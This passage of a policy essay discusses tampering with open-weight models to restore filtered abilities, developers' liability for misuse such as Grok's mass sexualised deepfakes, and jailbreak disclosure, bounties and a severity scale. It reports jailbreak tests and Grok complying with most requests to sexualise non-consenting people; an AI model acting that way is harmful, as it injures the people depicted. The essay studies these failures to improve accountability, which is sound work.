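Maiwald and colleagues found a less discouraging pattern in protein models, where larger models needed a larger share of the original training to recover. It isn't clear which pattern would hold for the biggest language models, since neither team trained anything above 7 billion parameters. K3, on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion. Retraining a model that large would cost far more than $79, though an organised group could probably afford it.

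Developers may be able to make retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical text and, at regular intervals during training, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of it. At about a billion parameters, an attacker had to retrain the model on 2.09 million tokens of medical text before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model but grew with model size, which is encouraging. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount of text used in the model's original training.

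Some researchers doubt that filtering training data makes a model any harder to tamper with. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the apparent durability of the *Deep Ignorance* models came from incidental features of their weights. A developer shouldn't rely on a filter until independent experts have tried hard to undo its effects.

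A filtered model can also use information it is given. The *Deep Ignorance* models could answer questions on the missing subject when the prompt included a document containing the answer. An agent that searches the web might find such documents itself. Casper and colleagues think an ignorant model may be worse at searching, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test.

### Releasing later, or releasing less

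A developer that isn't sure about a model can sell hosted access first and publish the weights later. While the model is only hosted, the developer can watch how people misuse it and can still switch it off. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes its models, recommends such staged releases. The company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and to consider whether defenders are ready as well as whether the model is safe.

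The hosted stage can be very short. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking but set a new high for open ones, and that its safeguards didn't block offensive work. According to Data Points' *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot published the weights as promised. For K3.1 Pro, it again planned to wait about 12 days before publishing them. Outsiders can find a serious problem in that time, but the wait achieves little unless the developer is willing to postpone publishing the weights when they do.

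A company could also publish a weaker version of its model and keep the full one behind identity checks, for users such as vetted researchers. If it does this by filtering the training data, it has to pay for a separate training run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, in which one run produces versions with and without particular abilities, such as virology. The company would still have to test how easily people could train the missing ability back into the published version.

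### Whether to publish at all

Organisations have good reasons to want open models. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A business can keep working if its supplier goes bankrupt or if a government orders a withdrawal, as happened with Fable 5. Open models also put pressure on the few large suppliers to lower their prices.

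Outsiders can examine an open model far more closely than a hosted one. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. But an open-weight release can still leave the training data and development history hidden, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes.

Whether open weights help defenders is more contested. Moonshot says that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. *開放權重之爭* ("The dispute over open weights"), a post by the security blogger knightmare (2026), relays a report that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model while investigating an attack on itself, because commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish its defenders from attackers. The post also says that Nvidia, Meta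 and Microsoft signed a letter against broad limits on open weights, and that hardware and cloud companies gain when more people run models. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accuses a few leading labs of telling a story in which open models are dangerous and their own guarded models protect everybody. Both sides have money at stake, but that doesn't make either argument wrong.

According to knightmare, Anthropic's Amodei objects to open weights only for models with advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. That seems about right. For most models the benefits are widespread, and banks, websites and the police can usually learn to reduce the harm. But nobody can undo the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A developer shouldn't publish such a model unless expert testers have tried to restore the dangerous ability, with far more effort than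 $100 buys, and failed.

Hacking is a harder case because the same skill helps defenders, if they get enough time. Moonshot argues that the capability should spread gradually, which is a good reason to wait until defenders have had similar tools for a while. But three months seems a short wait when many organisations take longer than that to install an update.

### What the publisher still owes

After release, a publisher still controls its official download page, future versions of the model and any service it runs. Moonshot, for example, gives away its models' weights and also sells access to the models through its own service. It can filter requests and ban abusers there, so on that service it owes what any other hosting developer owes.

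A developer that publishes a model's weights owes the people who run the model a warning when it learns of a serious flaw. A travel agency that runs its booking assistant on an open model can restrict what the assistant may do, but only if somebody tells it that attackers have found a new way to hijack the model. The developer may have no list of such users, so it should offer a mailing list and post the warning wherever it distributes the model. The warning can explain the danger and the precautions without revealing the attack method.

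A fixed version of the model is worth publishing even though abusers will ignore it. Prompt injection harms the deployer and its customers, so they have good reason to install the fix. The publisher should make the fixed version the default download and supply updated filters with it. Casper and colleagues list replacing hazardous models as one available measure, and say that ending service can make a model much less accessible without eliminating it.

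Publishers also need to cooperate with the sites that host copies. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that their rules prohibit. Researchers have developed methods that use the weights to determine whether one model was derived from another. A publisher knows its own model best, so it could help sites apply these methods, and it could report altered copies that people advertise for abuse.

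Companies that run open models for paying customers matter even more when the model is large. At half a byte per parameter, a model of K3's size would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most people who want to use it will have to pay someone else to run it. Those companies can filter requests and close accounts, and a publisher could require them to do so in its licence. K3's weights did come with a restrictive licence. Commercial hosts might comply with such a condition because they have a business to protect, though criminals running their own copies would ignore it.

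## Denying responsibility for what users do

Forbidding abuse in a licence is a minimal step, but some developers argue that it frees them from any responsibility for what users do. In the short run, this is the cheapest response to misuse because the company doesn't change the product, but the flaw remains.

### Contracts, excuses and court pleadings

Developers often first deny responsibility in their terms of use, the contract people accept when they open an account. xAI, the Elon Musk company that built Grok and owned X, requires users to indemnify it, meaning they must cover its losses and legal costs. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI.) Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the clause, which extends to "your User Content or Outputs". A user who asks Grok for an illegal picture may therefore owe xAI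 money for a picture that xAI's own system generated.

Terms of use serve a proper purpose in showing honest customers the limits and giving the company grounds to close an account. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and many people whose photographs are put into an image tool never agreed to its terms. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over sexualised images that strangers had made of her with Grok, and xAI countersued under its terms. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms didn't apply because her claim did not concern her own use of the platform.

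xAI has also invoked its terms against other people suing over deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Their lawyers, KQED reports, say the company hasn't shown that their clients accepted those terms, some of which it revised in the middle of the lawsuit. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions.

A developer can also say that the supposed flaw is intended behaviour. Sometimes this is fair. Moussouris argued much the same about Fable 5, saying that Amazon's researchers had only got the model to do ordinary defensive work. But this defence is risky when the output is harmful, because the company can no longer say that a user defeated the safeguards. A lawyer told Reuters that xAI could face criminal liability in Britain if somebody proved that it had deliberately set Grok up to make non-consensual sexual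 images.

In court, developers usually argue that the user misused the product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its November 2025 answer, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI claimed that his own "misuse" had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". It also called his use of the chatbot unauthorised and "unforeseeable", and pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

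The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's argument that the teen repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. His family accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about the model's safety and tendency to flatter.

The referrals are evidence that OpenAI had tried to protect people in his position. They also weaken the claim that his use was unforeseeable. OpenAI had foreseen it clearly enough to forbid it in the terms and to train the model to respond to it, and the model's responses suggest that it repeatedly detected the danger. "Misuse" is also an odd word for what a child in crisis does with a product he first used for schoolwork. The defence makes more sense when an adult sets out to hurt somebody else, as a great many people did with Grok.

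### Millions of images in nine days

Grok has a public account on X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children and asking Grok, in a few plain words, to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok edited the pictures and posted them publicly, where the people in them and anyone they knew could see them.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

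Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose work Nolan describes, analysed what the account posted over 24 hours. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. People then checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.

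| Estimate | Period | Sexualised share | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | 85% | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | at least 41% | about 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | about 11,400 |

The last two hourly figures are averages, calculated from totals of 1.8 million and 3 million images. The estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women, while the centre included men and children and treated swimwear as sexual. People also used Grok much more on some days than on others. Neither method tests whether the person pictured had consented, or even existed, so the number of real victims is unknown.

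The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

### What X did, in order

Musk first reacted by posting laughing emojis, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown*. By 3 January, the Grok account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", quoted in Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Because a chatbot writes for that account, the post is weak evidence of what the company's managers knew or intended.

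Musk also warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The warning may have deterred a few people, but the tool kept running and the police had to find the offenders. Some victims told Nolan that X never answered their reports and left the images up.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, on the theory that it could identify anyone who had given it a credit card. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to get, and that the measure did nothing until after someone had made the picture. St. Clair said that many of her abusers were already paying. A British government spokesperson complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

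Conger and colleagues report that the limit still significantly reduced the number of images, so its critics overstated their case if they meant that it achieved nothing. But it had large gaps. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app kept making images for non-subscribers, and The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) found that they could still edit images too.

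On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis or other revealing clothing for any user. It also said that users in countries where such images are illegal could no longer generate them, but didn't name the countries. The second block depends on the user's location, so a woman whose own country bans these images gets no protection from a user in a country that allows them. X also promised to report people seeking child abuse material to the police "as necessary", which The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* called an ambiguous standard for something so serious.

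### Whether the blocks worked

The restrictions worked fairly well on the public account. Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But the app and the website still let people generate sexual images in private.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters. They asked Grok to alter clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and told it that the people pictured hadn't agreed to the changes. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had also warned that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

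At the end of January the reporters tried again, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82%. With so few requests, the drop could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so they didn't test whether Grok would refuse it.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

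Regulators have been slow. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after getting X to close an unrelated gap in its age checks for pornography. According to Ofcom's own notice, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it is still collecting evidence and hasn't reached even provisional findings, although The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (2026) described the narrowed case as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had broken the law.

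The European Commission opened its inquiry on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The French investigation is criminal. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors handed a wider case about X to investigating judges in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning in April.

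### "The user chose to do it"

Someone who asks for a picture of a colleague undressed knows what they are doing, and knows much better than any developer whether the colleague agreed. Blaming the software company may also lead abusers to feel that they did little wrong.

xAI relied on this argument in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make sexual images of adults and children. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* Grok makes, reports that the suit was the first of its kind. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". According to xAI, the man wrote misleading prompts to get past the safeguards. If that is true, he deserves the blame that xAI puts on him.

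The user's guilt doesn't clear xAI. If a night watchman knows that a lock is broken and leaves it, the burglar is fully to blame for the theft, but the watchman has still done something wrong. (Courts have their own rules about harm that passes through another person's wrongdoing.) Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that xAI alleges the man uploaded photographs from 8 December to 18 February. If so, he was still uploading them five weeks after X announced its blocks.

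Users' choices also do not explain the scale of the abuse. The number of images rose about 14-fold in nine days over the New Year, and X's users did not become that much more malicious in that time. They had an effortless tool, and the owner of the network had just shown them a joke version of what it could do. Many of the extra images were presumably harmless, but a company that decides how easy it is to abuse a tool also has much of the control over how often that abuse happens.

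### "The tool is general"

Nobody expects a camera maker or a telephone company to be responsible for everything its customers do, and few people would want either company to monitor them. A general AI model has far more uses than a camera, and a developer held responsible for them all would forbid many good ones, as Anthropic did to biologists when it launched Fable 5. The argument against holding developers responsible is strongest where harmful requests look just like innocent ones, as in much of computer security.

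Unlike a camera maker, which never sees the photograph, xAI received every request and produced every picture on its own servers. The Reuters reporters told Grok that the subject hadn't consented. The rival chatbots that refused are general tools too. A developer can fairly deny responsibility for harm that it can't reasonably separate from ordinary use, which covers much hacking but very few requests to undress a named colleague.

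xAI had also decided what sort of general tool to sell. In August 2025 it launched a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video. Virginia and Oregon allege in lawsuits filed in November 2026 that the company deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its competitors. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), a summary of another Wired report, mentions safety guidelines cited in the complaints that told Grok to assume good faith. These are allegations, and the courts haven't ruled on them.

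### "They could get it elsewhere"

Websites made only to undress people in photographs existed for years before Grok could do it. The EU banned these sites from 2 December 2026 and now requires providers of image tools to have adequate safeguards against such use (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A day later, nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*). If an abuser can get the same picture from another site in five minutes, a developer that refuses to make it has prevented very little. Anthropic's similar defence of Fable 5 was fairly persuasive because the company had tested the other models.

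Some of Grok's users would certainly have gone to other sites if X had switched image editing off, but it's hard to believe that most would have bothered. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. If that was the average for each site, Grok made about 17 times as many as the five combined, which made 395. If it was the figure for all five, Grok made about 85 times as many.

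The sites also lacked Grok's audience. A fake picture does more harm under the victim's own post, where her friends and employer can see it, than in a stranger's private folder. So this excuse may reduce what xAI owes for the pictures that people would have made anyway, but not what it owes for the rest.

### "No system is perfectly safe"

Every model that UK AISI had tested up to December 2025 could be exploited. If developers bore full blame for every successful exploit, careful developers would suffer along with careless ones, and some would stop offering their models to the public.

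This defence works for a company whose safeguards only an expert can beat, and only with a lot of work, but it doesn't help xAI, whose chatbot Grok granted 45 of 55 plain requests. xAI has to explain why Grok did so much worse than its competitors. The cost of prevention can't be the whole explanation, since three other companies had already paid it. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or at best one safety worker for every 28 million users.

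X also has little excuse for failing to foresee this danger, because it had a legal duty to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X may also have profited from the images. On 6 January its head of product announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the surge came from them. Profiting from misuse doesn't prove guilt, since every email provider makes a little money from fraudsters. But a company that gains from an activity can afford to make it safer, and it has a reason to delay doing so. According to Clubic,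 SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million before selling its shares to the public, so the images may end up losing the company money.

### Some of the blame or none of it

In much of the argument over Grok, people often treat the claim that a developer isn't the only one to blame as though it proved that the developer isn't to blame at all. The second claim is much stronger than the first, which is true of almost every developer whose product somebody misuses. Even OpenAI's answer in the Raine case allowed for shared blame with the words "in whole or in part", though that is a standard legal phrase and probably not a concession.

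A developer that deserves a small share of the blame for each abusive picture can still deserve a lot of blame in total. In the earlier example of the image-editing service, 1,000 users each made 20 abusive pictures a day. Suppose the developer deserves a tenth of the blame for each picture (the fraction is arbitrary). Its total blame for the day is then equivalent to full blame for 2,000 pictures, far more than that of any one user, who is responsible for 20.

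Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%, so blaming the developer doesn't make the offender less responsible. The cost of a lawsuit, however, has to be divided, and xAI's indemnity clause would put all of it on the user. Few individuals could pay for even one serious lawsuit, and if xAI also avoided paying, the victims would bear the loss.

### When a denial holds

Suppose a developer blocks requests to undress people in photos, tests the block against every published jailbreak and watches for abuse. A user spends three weeks inventing a new jailbreak and makes 40 pictures before staff close the account. The developer could have prevented this only with a filter so strict that it turned away many honest users, and it earned almost nothing from the abuser. It can honestly say that the harm wasn't its fault. It should still repair the filter, because nobody else can. It should also help the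 victims, because it is well placed to do so.

Once a method for exploiting a system is posted on a forum, the developer and everyone else know about it. From then on, the developer can credibly deny responsibility for its use only for about as long as a competent repair takes. If 1,000 people are using the method every day a month later, the developer has chosen to allow it.

By this standard, xAI might have had an excuse for the first few pictures, but a weak one, because it had sold a mode for explicit images since August. It had no excuse after 5 January, when Ofcom contacted X. X could have turned off image editing for everybody that day and left the rest of Grok working. Instead, it waited three days before limiting the feature to subscribers. At Oh's rate, Grok would have posted about 480,000 more sexually suggestive images in that time.

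A developer can also lose this excuse when someone warns it about a single user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says she reported her stalker to the company. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action against his account. The police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault. If she is right, OpenAI can't call what followed unforeseeable, however rare such cases are among its users.

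Developers have a bad reason to avoid finding out about flaws, since it is easier to deny responsibility for a flaw nobody told them about. Some companies accept no reports of jailbreaks at all. They shouldn't be able to plead ignorance afterwards, because reading the reports would have taken very little effort.

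## Reporting and disclosing flaws

Developers need a channel through which people can report jailbreaks. Makers of ordinary software have long relied on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the maker gets a set time to fix it, and the details then become public. AI companies that accept jailbreak reports have adopted the private reporting but mostly left out the deadline.

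### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for people who find security flaws and software makers since 1988. Suppose a student finds that strangers can read traffic passing through a popular home router, and the manufacturer ignores her emails. She can ask CERT/CC for help. Its staff check her report and decide whether to take the case; they turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept, they contact the manufacturer, help it develop and test a fix, and warn other companies whose products contain the same faulty part. CERT/CC usually shows the student and the manufacturer a draft of the public notice a week or two before publishing it.

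Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a notice about a flaw 45 days after the flaw is reported, whether or not a repair exists. Staff can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing an industry standard. If the manufacturer never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway.

Without a deadline, a manufacturer could put off the repair forever. In CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they have to publish everything themselves to force the company to act. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. It also treats the reporter as the owner of the information, free to publish it at any time.

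Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduce disclosure to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this flaw, and who else needs to know? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". They don't think there is a perfect way to disclose a flaw. Announcing one that nobody can yet do anything about gives attackers an advantage, but staying silent leaves the product's owners exposed without their knowing it.

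### What is different about AI

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models. In April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two methods that each got past the safeguards of several AI services. So the existing system for disclosing software vulnerabilities can handle at least some jailbreaks. But someone who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't know which other models share it. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report flaws aren't checking every supplier, or every business that builds on those suppliers' models, for the same weakness.

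Companies tend to leave it to the person who finds a flaw to notify every affected organisation. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who discovers a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that warning a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

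Telling more companies also makes the secret harder to keep. If each company independently had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the publication date, the chance of a leak would be 2% with one company and about 22% with twelve (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22). This risk is a reason to give the companies that need the warning a short deadline.

Patches for machine-learning systems are often partial and costly, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that disclosures focus more on ways to reduce the harm than on patches. A public notice about a jailbreak might therefore describe the type of safeguard that failed and how deployers can protect themselves, but leave out the wording that worked.

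The time the companies need for repairs also varies more than it does for routers. Householder and colleagues note that online services can update most customers quickly, while household devices may need physical replacement. A hosted model resembles an online service, so 45 days should be plenty for a first repair. No embargo is long enough for copies of an open-weight model, and the published details should stay vague for as long as people use those copies.

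The evidence can be dangerous too. The student with the router can demonstrate the flaw on her own equipment without hurting anybody. A person reporting a jailbreak for chemical weapons has to show that the model gave real instructions, which leaves both the reporter and the company with a copy of them. With child sexual abuse material, possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few give any guidance on handling such evidence. The safest report explains the method in full and includes as little of the output as possible, since the company can reproduce the rest itself.

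### Bounties and secrecy agreements

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that many companies have no clear policy on reporting AI flaws. Only 16%, generally companies that provide models, specified which AI problems people could report. Another 44% didn't mention AI in their policies, and 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive reports at all.

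In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the route is a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs all year and gives participants free access to a copy of the company's latest model with the current classifiers in place, so they can test what the public uses. But only people whose applications the company accepts can submit a report.

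Participants must also sign a secrecy agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's forbids them to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under traditional coordinated disclosure, the finder would stay quiet for a few months and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. These agreements set no end date for the silence, and it isn't clear whether they let someone tell a competitor about a jailbreak that also works on its model.

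Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in an article why anyone would sign away the right to speak just to tell a company what is wrong with it, perhaps without pay. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report anything. These comments show that some interested testers were put off, but not how many capable testers stay away.

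Some secrecy is necessary. A prompt that gets weapons instructions out of a model should stay private even after the repair, because a small change might make it work again. Companies have a much weaker case for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long they took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let finders describe their work in general terms once the company has made a repair or a reasonable period has passed. Finders could warn governments and other affected developers at any time. These agreements would protect the public about as well as the present ones do, though they would do less to protect companies' reputations.

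A person who stays outside the bounties has few options. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Companies often promise not to pursue security researchers who act in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme. Posting the method on social media would alert both the developer and people who want to use it. The person could also sell the method. Anthropic has warned, in a passage that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, that a malicious finder might be tempted to turn to the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

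### Anthropic's open programme for hacking jailbreaks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a website that handles flaw reports for many companies. Researchers can use it to report possible jailbreaks that let people use the model for hacking. The programme is unpaid and open to anybody, and it doesn't require a secrecy agreement. Participants may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and they can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

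Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the danger, explains the contrast with weapons. Anthropic badly needed to show the US government that it could deal with hacking jailbreaks, and it had no such need in biology. This probably explains most of the contrast. There is also a reasonable argument for more caution about biology, since a company can fix its software after somebody publishes an attack but can't make people immune to a published pathogen. But this is an argument for hiding the dangerous details, which an open programme could also do, and not for turning reporters away.

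An agreement on timing is also weaker than a deadline. In the HackerOne terms for its general security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but tells them to wait for written confirmation. Researchers who follow these terms can't publish if the confirmation never comes. A clause letting them publish after 45 or 90 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer, would solve this and put very little burden on an honest company.

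### Companies that don't accept jailbreaks

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run. These programmes cover traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. SpaceXAI's bounty terms give an email address for complaints about the model's behaviour. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

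One unanswered email doesn't prove that nobody read it, and the company may have repaired the flaw quietly. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether to send more information, warn other developers or give up. The email does make it harder for xAI to say that it didn't know its safeguards could fail this way. (Some companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports for fear that the records will turn up in court.)

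Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given only a few examples. They also tried the buttons. One lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but nobody acknowledges the complaint. The other is for reporting illegal content, and its form includes a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

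Google is right about the underlying weakness, which nobody knows how to remove from a language model, but wrong about individual jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a classifier against the bypass Amazon reported and had Fable 5 back on sale within three weeks. If some repairs do take years, a company should want to hear about the problem as early as possible. Google does accept some related reports. Longpre and colleagues found that its programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

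People who find flaws have more chances to earn money than they did in August. OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Both should attract skilled people who look for flaws deliberately, but they do less for a chemist who finds a jailbreak by accident during ordinary work and wants a contact who will read the report.

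### How severe is a jailbreak?

A team that gets 200 reports a week has to know which to open first. Ordinary software has a standard severity score for this. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one even more, because nobody can fully solve the problem and companies must decide what to fix first. During the June suspension of Fable 5, the two sides couldn't agree how serious one jailbreak was. Afterward, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

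The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or real help to people who are already experts | Nothing that existing tools can't do |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task the same method works on | Many targets and types of attack | A single software flaw |
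| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the method into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Already public, or might as well be | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, of the sort found in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

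Each CJS level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 (5 × 5 × 5), so a company that fixes 50 low-severity jailbreaks before a critical one has its priorities wrong.

The level reached by adding the scores is a minimum, which an assessor can raise but not lower. Anthropic lists some reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something terrible, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix will be ready soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. For example, if the scores put a jailbreak at medium but fixing it will take three months, the company could rate it high.

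### The Log4Shell example

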